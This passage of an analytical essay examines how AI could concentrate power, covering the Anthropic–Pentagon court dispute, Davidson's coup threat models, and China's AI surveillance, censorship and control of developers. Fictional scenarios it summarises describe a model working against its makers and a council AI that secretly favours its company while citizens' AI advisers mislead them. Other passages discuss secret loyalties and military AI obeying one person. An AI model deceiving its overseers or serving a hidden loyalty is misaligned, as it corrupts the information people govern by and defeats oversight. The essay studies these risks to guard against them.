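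Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses that the president in Davidson's scenario would most want. Autonomous weapons could replace reluctant soldiers, and mass surveillance could find opponents early. A rule allowing "all lawful uses" offers little protection if, as Davidson fears, the law permits machines that simply obey the president. But Anthropic's restrictions were also weak. They existed only in a contract, and the district court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon could also turn to a more willing supplier. Competition between developers makes it harder for any one chief executive to seize power, but it also lets a president choose the company that objects least.

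The administration had a democratic argument as well as a military one, because voters elected the president but had no say in who runs Anthropic. In April, MeriTalk quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, and the legal dispute was over whether it could also punish the company for refusing.

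Hegseth had labeled Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models it had already delivered, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. Officials still said they didn't trust the company, partly because it had criticized them in the press. Lin found that they had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also pointed out that the threat to use the Defense Production Act made no sense if officials really feared sabotage, because invoking the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

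The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on September 25, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon in the case under the other law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The two judges in the majority, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had already questioned at the hearing in May whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, sharply criticized the decision at that hearing.

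Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies.

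The dispute belongs at the third step, operational integration, where the armed forces come to depend on a model and so demand it on their own terms. But it did not end in a handover, since Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic, and the company kept its two restrictions, though it lost a customer. The government did compel Anthropic in June, through export licensing, but that concerned the release of its models.

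Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of the computer and communications industry, which had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic and the industry both have an interest in the outcome. Even so, other developers that have watched a competitor report billions of dollars in lost business might comply before anyone threatens them, and the matter would never reach a court.

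### Would public ownership disperse power?

In early June 2026, Trump showed interest in the public owning shares in the leading AI developers. The Cairo Review treats his administration's earlier stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent. Share ownership doesn't correspond exactly to any of the four steps. A small stake without voting rights would bring in money but no control, whereas a large one with board seats might let officials influence which models a company builds and who receives them.

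Spencer Ackerman, who wants to nationalize the developers, and the R Street Institute, which opposes government control, have each identified a real danger. Nationalization would end the exclusive access that chief executives have by default, but someone would have to operate the models on the public's behalf. If that job went to the executive branch, the president's appointees would control the models, and no private company would be left to refuse an order as Anthropic did.

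Owning shares in AI companies might also change whom the government serves. 80,000 Hours warns that if AI companies provided most of the government's revenue, officials would have less reason to look after citizens and more reason to please the companies. Large public shareholdings could increase that dependence, because the government would profit whenever the companies grew. Paying the dividends directly to citizens might reduce the problem, though citizens would still have no say in what the AI did.

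Public ownership could help if the law placed several institutions in charge. Congress could control the project's budget and appoint independent inspectors, and courts could hear complaints about how officials used the models. These protections would be hard to apply to a classified project, and officials are most likely to classify the strongest models.

### When companies and officials govern together

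Officials and executives might also share control, which would create a different danger from rule by either side alone. The company would contribute the AI and the people who understand it, and the government would contribute legal authority, soldiers and the power to keep secrets. While the two are separate, each has reasons to expose or obstruct the other's abuses. If they govern together, outsiders may have nobody on the inside to speak for them.

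*AI 2027* describes a small, fictional version of this. The White House and OpenBrain, the leading developer, set up an oversight committee of company and government representatives. When evidence emerges that the newest model is working against its makers, the committee's ten members decide whether to keep using it. The public has no part in the decision, although it affects everyone. The story has two endings, and each follows from a 6–4 vote.

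80,000 Hours tells a longer story about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at research as human scientists, and competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it places all American AI development in a classified program called Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

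By 2032, AI companies account for most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI, investment and the redistribution of income. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks it, so he drops the proposal. The council's AI has been quietly favoring Apex, but weaker systems can't detect this. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers tell them it is in the national interest.

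By 2035 the executives' AI drafts most of the council's proposals, and their models assess the options. Their security rules determine what the other members can read. The executives could take over the council openly but don't need to.

The president is one of the losers in this story. His government created Project Fortress to bring AI under control, but within a few years he can't block a merger. The government gains formal authority, but the company still decides what the officials who exercise it know. The story is therefore an objection to the idea that danger simply passes from the company to the president at the handover.

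The scenario relies partly on an undetectable bias in Apex's models, a kind of secret loyalty that may be hard to achieve. But Apex would have considerable influence even if its AI were honest, because it provides the council's information and holds a third of the votes. The council would be harder to capture if it bought its advice from several suppliers and used one company's AI to check another's, or if it had to report to Congress.

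### Davidson's order of preference

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson compared three ways of organizing AI development and considered the existing arrangement the worst. He said that very little constrained the companies, and that no specific rule prevented a president from demanding AI without safeguards for use across the government and army. If there were only a few companies, they might be in a weak position to refuse such a demand.

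Filan asked Davidson about a large federal push to build powerful AI and integrate it closely with the government, which Filan thought would probably be bad. Davidson answered that a single national project could be safer, but only if it were carefully designed to prevent coups.

He preferred several companies working under strict rules on safety and transparency. Outsiders could then watch the companies, and no single project would produce all the AI that the government used. He also wanted someone to monitor the use of large amounts of computing power, in the government as well as in the companies. A coup might involve AI that officials were authorized to run, so looking only for systems that had escaped control wouldn't be enough.

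Since Davidson gave this ranking in 2025, the government has gained earlier access to new models, so the existing arrangement now constrains companies a little more. The June order does much less about his other concern, because giving officials a model sooner doesn't limit what a president may do with it. He acknowledged one disagreement with people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control. Some of them would prefer a single project, while fear of a coup is a reason to keep several.

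### What could still stop a president

Courts can act against a president's AI policy. Within weeks of the February announcements, a court stopped the administration from enforcing its wider ban on Claude. But in April an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". A president preparing to take power would probably also invoke national security, and he might do so during a real conflict.

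Courts also need someone to bring a case. Anthropic sued because it had lost contracts, and it had support from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A company that quietly agreed to the president's terms would have no reason to sue, and people outside a classified project might not know there was anything to challenge. Finally, judges can rely on officials and soldiers to respect their rulings today, but if machines took over those jobs, rulings would have force only to the extent that the machines obeyed the law.

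Congress has stronger powers than the courts, but they are harder to use. It can refuse to pay for a weapon, and the Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time. It could require military AI to reject illegal orders, or prohibit any system that answers to one person. But a president could veto such a law. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, removing him from office takes two-thirds of the Senate, and lawmakers from his own party may not want to do either. The Cairo Review also suggests that federal authority may grow more through improvised responses to successive crises than through legislation, which would favor the president because he can act in a day.

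Elections may be too slow to constrain a president. 80,000 Hours points out that very rapid progress could leave election cycles with little influence over events, and that misinformation and lobbying could distort the results. If progress became ten times faster, a four-year term would contain forty years of progress at the old speed. A president elected in stage 1 might not face voters again until stage 4. Voters could then remove him only if the officials who count the votes and the forces that guard government buildings accepted the result.

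The states run those elections, which makes a national result harder to falsify than if a single federal agency ran them. Governors also command their own National Guard units, although a president can call the units into federal service. State AI laws give some protection against company leaders, but they don't govern how a president commands the armed forces. Federalism protects people mainly because an illegal order would need the cooperation of thousands of state and local officials, many of whom don't depend on the president for their jobs.

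Davidson and Filan discussed a much harder case on AXRP, in which California illegally declares independence with wide support from the rest of the country. Human soldiers would have to decide whether to intervene, whereas an automated army's design would already determine what it did, even if no one had considered the question. Filan worried that AI that always enforced the letter of the law could make a country too rigid, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson suggested that AI might follow its best prediction of what Supreme Court justices would decide if they acted in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, the army could follow justices who had joined a coup.

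His more immediate proposal is for lawmakers, judges and officers to agree early that AI must follow the law, that nobody may use it to increase the partisan power of those in office, and that many people instead of one should control military systems. A president could still try to overturn such an agreement, but the people whose cooperation he still needed would oppose him. Their influence is therefore greatest before stage 4, while the armed forces still depend on human soldiers.

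## The view that China's rulers are the main danger from the outset

China's leader has far fewer people to overcome than an American president does. The courts answer to the Chinese Communist Party, no other party can win an election, and the army's first duty is to the Party. Davidson said on AXRP that the rulers of fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, had already accomplished "the first half or more" of an executive coup. They could use their existing power to push AI loyal to them into every part of society. He thought this worryingly likely and said preventing it sometimes felt a bit hopeless.

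In the United States, the most dangerous actor may change when authority over the models passes from companies to officials. In China, the Party-state already has that authority, at least formally. On this view, the same few people at the top of the Party are therefore the main danger at every stage.

### Completing an autocracy

Elections and courts already can't remove China's rulers. A rival inside the Party or a mass uprising still could, but AI might help the leader stop both. Nobody could then remove him, yet the change would hardly look like a coup, because he would hold the same titles and the Party would still govern.

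Davidson partly agrees that China has less to lose than a democracy does, because past coups mostly struck countries that were already badly governed and so did less damage than a coup in the United States would. But autocracies have also had weaknesses that limited how long they lasted. Rulers fall out with their allies, for example, and an economy run from the top tends to work badly. Davidson suggested that a ruler with loyal AI might avoid the economic weakness by leaving ordinary business decisions to markets and having the AI make the important ones, though he had not worked out whether this would succeed.

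Foreigners can do little about it. American companies could refuse to sell their best AI to autocrats, or sell them versions that won't help centralize power. Davidson expects this only to delay the problem, because China will develop powerful AI of its own and sell it to other autocracies. He also isn't keen on one country intervening in another's affairs. His remaining hope is that people who still have some power in these societies will recognize the danger early and outmaneuver the head of state.

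### A ruler's two problems

If the past is a guide, the allies a dictator needs in order to rule, such as Party leaders and generals, matter more than crowds in the street. The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that every dictator has two problems, controlling the public and sharing power with these allies, any of whom might turn on him. No court can hold the dictator and his allies to a bargain, and either side may resort to violence.

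Svolik collected data on the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders from the government, inner circle or security forces | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
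| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The figures exclude leaders who died naturally or left by a regular procedure, and they cover all kinds of dictatorships, many much weaker than China's. They still show that a ruler who has subdued the public has dealt with only the less common cause of dictators' downfall.

The two problems can also combine. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. He ordered the security forces to disperse it, but protests spread across the country and succeeded because the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a military court soon had him executed.

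Svolik distinguishes contested autocracies, in which the ruler's allies can still restrain him by threatening to remove him, from established ones, in which he has become too strong for that. Rulers usually move from the first to the second gradually. Their allies are never sure that a rebellion would work, so they let small encroachments pass until they are too weak to resist. Historians of China describe such a change in Mao Zedong, who listened to other interests in the system before 1958 and later overrode them. Established autocrats rarely lose power to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Qaddafi.

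Formal institutions can slow this process. When a body such as the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, meets regularly and under known rules, its members can see sooner that the leader is taking more than his share. In 2012 Svolik used China as an example of a dictatorship where leaders changed in a regular way. But China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as Party leader in 2022. China has probably moved closer to an established autocracy, but outsiders can't tell whether Xi's colleagues could still remove him.

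AI helps China's rulers control the public before it can protect a ruler from his allies. Cameras, censorship software and language models already help the Party control the public at stage 1. Protecting a ruler from his allies would take AI that could replace them, or at least the officials and soldiers they command, and that arrives only at stage 4. The danger from China's rulers therefore starts high, because the Party is becoming harder to challenge from below. It rises again at stage 4, when the danger from a single leader peaks because he might no longer need the Party.

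### AI surveillance and censorship

Popular uprisings depend on people learning that others share their grievances, much as coups depend on what soldiers believe about other soldiers. Nicholas Bequelin, a former Asia director at Amnesty International, writes in *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, that public anger over corruption or unsafe food regularly breaks through censorship in China. He says the country's rulers aim to keep that anger from becoming a lasting memory of resistance, not to censor everything. He cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who calls China a "sentinel state" because it tries to find and neutralize threats before they take shape.

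Chatbots give the Party a new way to do this, since people increasingly ask them to explain what they see. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested how models describe politically sensitive images. They used 160 images on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and protests over Tibet, plus three control groups of harmless images. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to explain each image's likely meaning in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

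Alibaba's model Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images when used through Alibaba's international cloud service. The same model on an American company's servers answered 98% of them in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Much of the censorship therefore came from filters that Alibaba's service placed around the model, but some seems to be part of the model itself and to depend on the user's language. Alibaba's service also refused some of the control images, which showed protests unconnected with China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, so it apparently treated protest in general as sensitive.

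Users can at least see when a model refuses to answer. When asked in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest, Ernie, a model from the search company Baidu, mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of this religious movement. When asked in Simplified Chinese, it instead warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". Someone who asked only in Chinese would have no sign that anything was missing. The American models also showed some caution, and ChatGPT often signaled that it was moderating its answer. The results for DeepSeek's model were hard to interpret because it may have been too weak to recognize what some pictures meant.

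National rules encourage this behavior. A 2025 standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5% of acceptable ones. A set of test questions accompanying the rules classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

Other systems monitor what people do. In 2022, during protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited some demonstrators who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. In Shanghai's Pudong district, a "City Brain" collects data on traffic, waste and public safety, and by 2021 it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district ordered software from Baidu to detect crowds and raise an alarm. Ryan and colleagues did not check every claim about what such systems can do, and they warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. They also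 judge that AI in the justice system increases existing threats but does not create a new type.

An earlier study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), tried to measure whether the technology works. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. It then compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time.

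Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Richer or faster-changing places might have had both more unrest and more purchases, so the economists also looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather, which officials don't control. For that unrest, the effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

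They used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, so the cause was probably the policing rather than some general feature of wealthier places. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer staff afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. Even at stage 1, then, AI slightly reduced the number of people whose cooperation the state needed.

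The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract of this kind, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and many were for commercial customers. Government spending on repression was therefore funding innovation, some of which could be used for further repression. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and the Party had survived for decades without it. Their data are also older than today's language models. But their results suggest that a ruler can gain from AI long before it can replace officials or soldiers.

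### Keeping company founders from becoming rivals

In the United States, founders and chief executives might be the first to have the means to seize power. China's rulers have several ways besides model registration to stop founders and chief executives in their own country.

The Party has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. A branch in a private company spreads Party policy and gives officials contacts, possibly including senior managers, who may hear about the company's plans. The branch doesn't normally choose the chief executive.

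The state also buys special stakes, often called golden shares, which are usually about 1% of a subsidiary. They are too small to matter financially, but they can come with a board seat and a say over certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. A founder who planned to use the company's AI against the state would have to hide the plan from such a director and from the Party branch, though neither would necessarily understand what engineers had trained a model to do.

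The best-known warning to founders came in November 2020, when the authorities suspended Ant Group's public listing days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history. Jack Ma, who had built the financial company alongside Alibaba, had recently criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators later forced Ant to restructure. The Diplomat attributes the intervention to Ant's growing power. Ma largely disappeared from public view. Beraja and colleagues write that the authorities detained him for months, but The Diplomat says he in effect went into hiding, and The Ideas Letter mentions only a five-year eclipse.

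Ma's money, fame and hundreds of millions of customers did not protect him. Anthropic could at least challenge the Pentagon in court, but a Chinese founder has no comparable protection, because the courts answer to the same Party as the regulators. Bequelin adds that a businessperson who misjudges politics can lose property and freedom, and that relatives and colleagues may suffer too.

These instruments make it unlikely that a Chinese founder could do openly what American executives can. They don't rule out a secret loyalty, but the founder would be taking a much greater risk, because Chinese officials can act before they have proof. A founder might be more dangerous as somebody's ally. Bequelin notes that companies cultivate quiet ties with officials to influence policy or survive changes in it. An official with ambitions of his own might want such a tie to gain access to the company's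 AI.

### Why the elite is a harder problem

At stage 1, the Party's AI still depends on people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. Software can remove a banned phrase in seconds, but it struggles with satire, coded jokes and sudden changes in what the Party will tolerate. The researchers expect this reliance on human reviewers to shrink as AI improves.

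Even where AI doesn't replace officials, it makes it harder for them to quietly delay or ignore orders. In Shanghai, prosecutors must give a reason and send an approval form to a superior if they want to drop a case that their AI system recommends prosecuting, or if they prefer probation when it recommends prison. In Xinjiang, where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early surveillance software wrongly classified some people as high risk, and the police had orders to follow it anyway.

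Such tools work best on junior officials. A Politburo member can show leniency without a computer's approval, and a general has thousands of soldiers who are used to obeying him. The leader could have AI read his colleagues' messages and track whom they meet, which would make a conspiracy harder to organize. But the system would need people to run it, and they would learn a great deal about everyone, possibly including the leader.

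Loyal AI could eventually solve this problem by doing the work of the officials and soldiers whom the elite commands. The Party could introduce it openly through national programs such as AI+, which began in August 2025 and aims to have the newest AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of key economic and governance areas by 2027. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that Beijing wants general AI under Party-state governance and is extending AI agents into public administration and security. Most of this may be meant to improve public services and the economy, but it also removes people who could refuse orders from each office that AI takes over.

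The policy leaves open whether the AI would ultimately obey the Party or Xi Jinping. The AI+ documents require Party leadership throughout and name Xi Jinping Thought as their guide. The distinction matters little while Xi and the Party agree. If they disagreed, a system loyal to the Party would have to decide who spoke for the Party, while a system loyal only to Xi would side with him against the Politburo. Unless the designers settled this openly, Xi's colleagues might learn whom the system obeyed only in a crisis.

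### Who could still resist

Senior Party figures have the best claim to replace a leader, as Leonid Brezhnev and his allies did when they removed Nikita Khrushchev from the Soviet leadership in 1964. The plotters had to sound one another out first, and any of them could have told Khrushchev. Surveillance makes such conversations more dangerous, even if it only makes people suspect that someone is listening.

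The army could refuse to enforce the leader's decisions. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's main armies, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, other officers obeyed, and the army went in. In Romania later that year, by contrast, the army as a whole stopped obeying the leader. An officer in China today would know that Xi has removed many powerful people. Ryan and colleagues mention General Zhang Yang, who reportedly killed himself in 2017 during an investigation.

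The security services have a different advantage, because they operate much of the surveillance. A security chief could hide a plot from the leader, or invent one to get rid of a competitor. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had run Tunisia's national security before he removed the president in 1987 and took his place. Rulers know this danger and often divide the work among agencies that watch one another. An AI system that combined all their data would be more useful to the ruler, but it would also give more power to whoever controlled it.

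All of these people might have their best chance during a succession. Loyal AI can protect a ruler from his colleagues, but he will still die or become too ill to govern. Hafez al-Asad of Syria spent his last years eliminating anyone who might challenge his son Bashar. A ruler with loyal AI could try to secure the succession by ordering it to obey his heir. If the AI instead obeyed whoever held the office, the first person to take the office would control the AI and might be impossible to remove, so winning a succession struggle would matter more.

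AI may not favor the man already in power, because a general, a security chief or a contender for the succession could use it too. It could help a rival plan, predict who would join him and persuade them. He might need only a small share of the automated forces, if the rest stayed passive. Filan imagined an admiral who made his robot soldiers loyal to himself instead of the president. He also brought up Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader. Prigozhin started a march on Moscow in 2023 and then gave up, but he showed that an insider with his own troops can suddenly become a threat even in a strong autocracy.

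Davidson's reply about singular loyalty also applies here, since a rival can't load his own AI into robots that the government controls. Davidson made the same point about an automated government agency, saying that a rival's AI could analyze the agency's decisions and recommend different ones but would have no legal authority to act. He was speaking about coups in general and about an American president, but the argument seems at least as strong in China, where the leader faces less opposition to his choice of military software.

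He did make an exception for organizations that still employ people. Officials who use AI in their work could switch to a rival's AI or follow its advice. The reply is therefore convincing at stage 4 but much weaker before then. At stage 3, a contender with access to a top developer's best model could get advice as good as the leader's, and both would still need human officers to carry it out. But if only the leader had such a model, he might use it to find out which colleagues were wavering.

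Some contenders may not want to limit the leader's power at all. A general who defeated him could keep the surveillance systems and obedient military AI for himself. To prevent this, members of the elite would have to insist that several people jointly control military AI while the leader still needed their support. They might succeed in a contested autocracy, but if Xi is already an established autocrat, even proposing joint control could end their careers.

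## The view that Beijing steers its developers and still depends on them

The Party can punish a founder, but on this view it still depends on researchers at private companies to build better AI models. That gives the companies enough bargaining strength to limit how far officials can go in giving them orders, though far too little to challenge the Party. If officials go too far anyway, they may delay the AI that could free China's leader from relying on other people.

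### Steering instead of seizing

The Cairo Review calls China's method state steering, or directing private firms without owning them. Officials set technical standards, review how companies handle data and security, and give public contracts to firms that fit national plans. They also influence who gets computing power. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises is pressing them to invest more in computing and to collaborate on open-source AI, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services. The state also steers firms with money. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state-backed investment is changing the way technology companies raise funds.

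Beijing has so many tools for steering companies that it has little need to seize one, and doing so could backfire. The Cairo Review calls this a paradox of control. Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but it can't order a company to be inventive. The best engineers might leave, managers might start working for bureaucrats instead of customers, and the company might release new versions more slowly. A nationalized developer could fall behind even if the state gave it privileged access to computers. In its policy documents, the Chinese government promises better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials know about the problem.

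The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) went further, arguing that the Party-state's own controls were the biggest obstacle to its success in AI. In early 2025, DeepSeek came close to the best American systems with its R1 model while working under those controls, so they were evidently less crippling than the article had suggested. But DeepSeek was then a little-known start-up linked to a hedge fund, and its success seems to have surprised China's leaders. That supports the paradox, since if officials had directed the whole industry, they might never have picked DeepSeek.

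### When Beijing loosens and when it tightens

A company's bargaining strength depends partly on how worried Beijing is about falling behind. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The economy matters too, because hurting technology companies is riskier for a government that badly needs growth. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

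| Period | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economy | Treatment of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Large fines, investigations and new rules on content |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules and more attention to growth |
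| From early 2025 | Near the frontier again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Public support, but closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The third period has the clearest case of companies changing a rule. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and their models' answers, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, while large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. The state planning agency, which is responsible for economic growth, signed it directly after the internet regulator, an indication of the agency's growing influence over AI policy.

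The companies succeeded because Beijing was afraid of slowing them down. As Chinese AI gains ground, that fear should fade and developers should lose leverage. This prediction was less certain in 2025 than it would have been earlier, because the two influences on Beijing conflicted for the first time since 2017, with confidence in Chinese AI favoring tighter control and the weak economy favoring restraint.

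Four periods are not much evidence for a general rule, especially since Singer and Sheehan identified the pattern afterward. The first period also fits imperfectly, because the economy was growing well and officials were still lenient. Feeling behind in technology seems to have been enough to make them so.

### What Beijing did in 2026

Chinese AI did gain ground. By July 2026 a model from the start-up Z.ai had come close to the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Beijing also tightened control, as the argument implies, but most of the year's measures kept people and technology in the country without directing what developers build.

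Officials had begun restricting travel earlier. Singer and Sheehan mention reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports by mid-2025 because they knew things that might count as state secrets. In 2026, some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, repeats that report and adds that the limits are not a blanket ban. National rules in force since September 15 also let officials stop people from leaving if they have broken export controls in a way that might endanger China's industrial or technological security.

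These limits keep researchers in China but don't determine what they work on. Still, an executive whose children need permission to travel has a reason to agree to an official's requests. Beijing could also lose talent because of the limits, as the paradox of control predicts. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Bloomberg report, says that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating. Some may leave before they are important enough for the limits to apply to them.

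The state also restricted who could buy a company. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the authorities tightened the rules for overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. During the year they also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. Founders therefore can't count on escaping supervision by relocating or selling to an American company. But the order only barred Meta from owning Manus. The start-up kept raising money and, according to Peng, had secured $500 million by October.

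In June and early July, officials discussed more direct controls on the models themselves. According to a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense and restricting who could fund start-ups. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed reviewing advanced open-source models and barring the most sensitive ones from public release, or keeping them within China. To enforce such limits, officials would need to know about a company's models before their release. Even then, officials would be controlling who could use a finished model, and the company would still decide how to train it.

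The October 16 proposal was narrower than those talks had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports the main thresholds, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The list would cover a large model if its training took more than 10^26 calculations, if it has more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a category of especially sensitive national data, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

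The exceptions are generous. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview on the Phoenix news site, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies would get licenses almost as soon as they applied if they were releasing AI technology openly, building their own computing centers abroad, or having chips manufactured there. The spokesperson also said the ministry had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. Their advice may have softened the draft, as lobbying did in 2023, though officials may have wanted Chinese models to spread abroad anyway.

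Companies had to start registering certain exports immediately, before the rules were final. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), covers sales of technology to foreigners, licenses for use abroad and any change that gives a foreign owner control. A company has to name the recipient and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price. These basic requirements don't cover how the company trains its models or uses them internally. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process by October 22, six days after the announcement, and the broadcaster reported that AI companies could carry on business as usual. The process gives the state a record of what leaves the country and a chance to refuse, but it doesn't involve the state in the research.

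The rules may still become stricter. They were a proposal when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) discussed them on November 2, and the public had until November 15 to comment.

In September, China's internet regulator began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, another developer, had sent their users' conversations to Anthropic's model Claude. InternetUA says a report by Anthropic prompted the investigation. The report alleged that Moonshot had sent more than 23 million requests between May and July, and that DeepSeek had sent 12.1 million in 14 days in July. The regulator can therefore question how a company handles data while building its models. But it seems to have acted only after an American competitor published its allegations, even though it had supervised both companies for years.

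The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed investors then joined DeepSeek's October funding round of nearly $16 billion. Their stake could eventually give the state more say over DeepSeek's work than any of the export rules do. How much say it gives depends on what rights came with the shares.

The measures of 2026 support half of the prediction. Beijing tightened control as Chinese AI improved, but developers kept enough leverage to win easy terms for much of their business abroad. The economy may help explain this leverage, since strict controls could have damaged the boom in technology exports that China Briefing links to third-quarter growth of 4.5%. Confidence may not explain the tightening, because Chinese officials were also deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, and Singer and Sheehan's argument implies that a government that feared it was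 behind would have loosened control.

### What would make Beijing go further

The Cairo Review expects harsher measures only under certain conditions. The table lists its five, with the nearest recent development to each.

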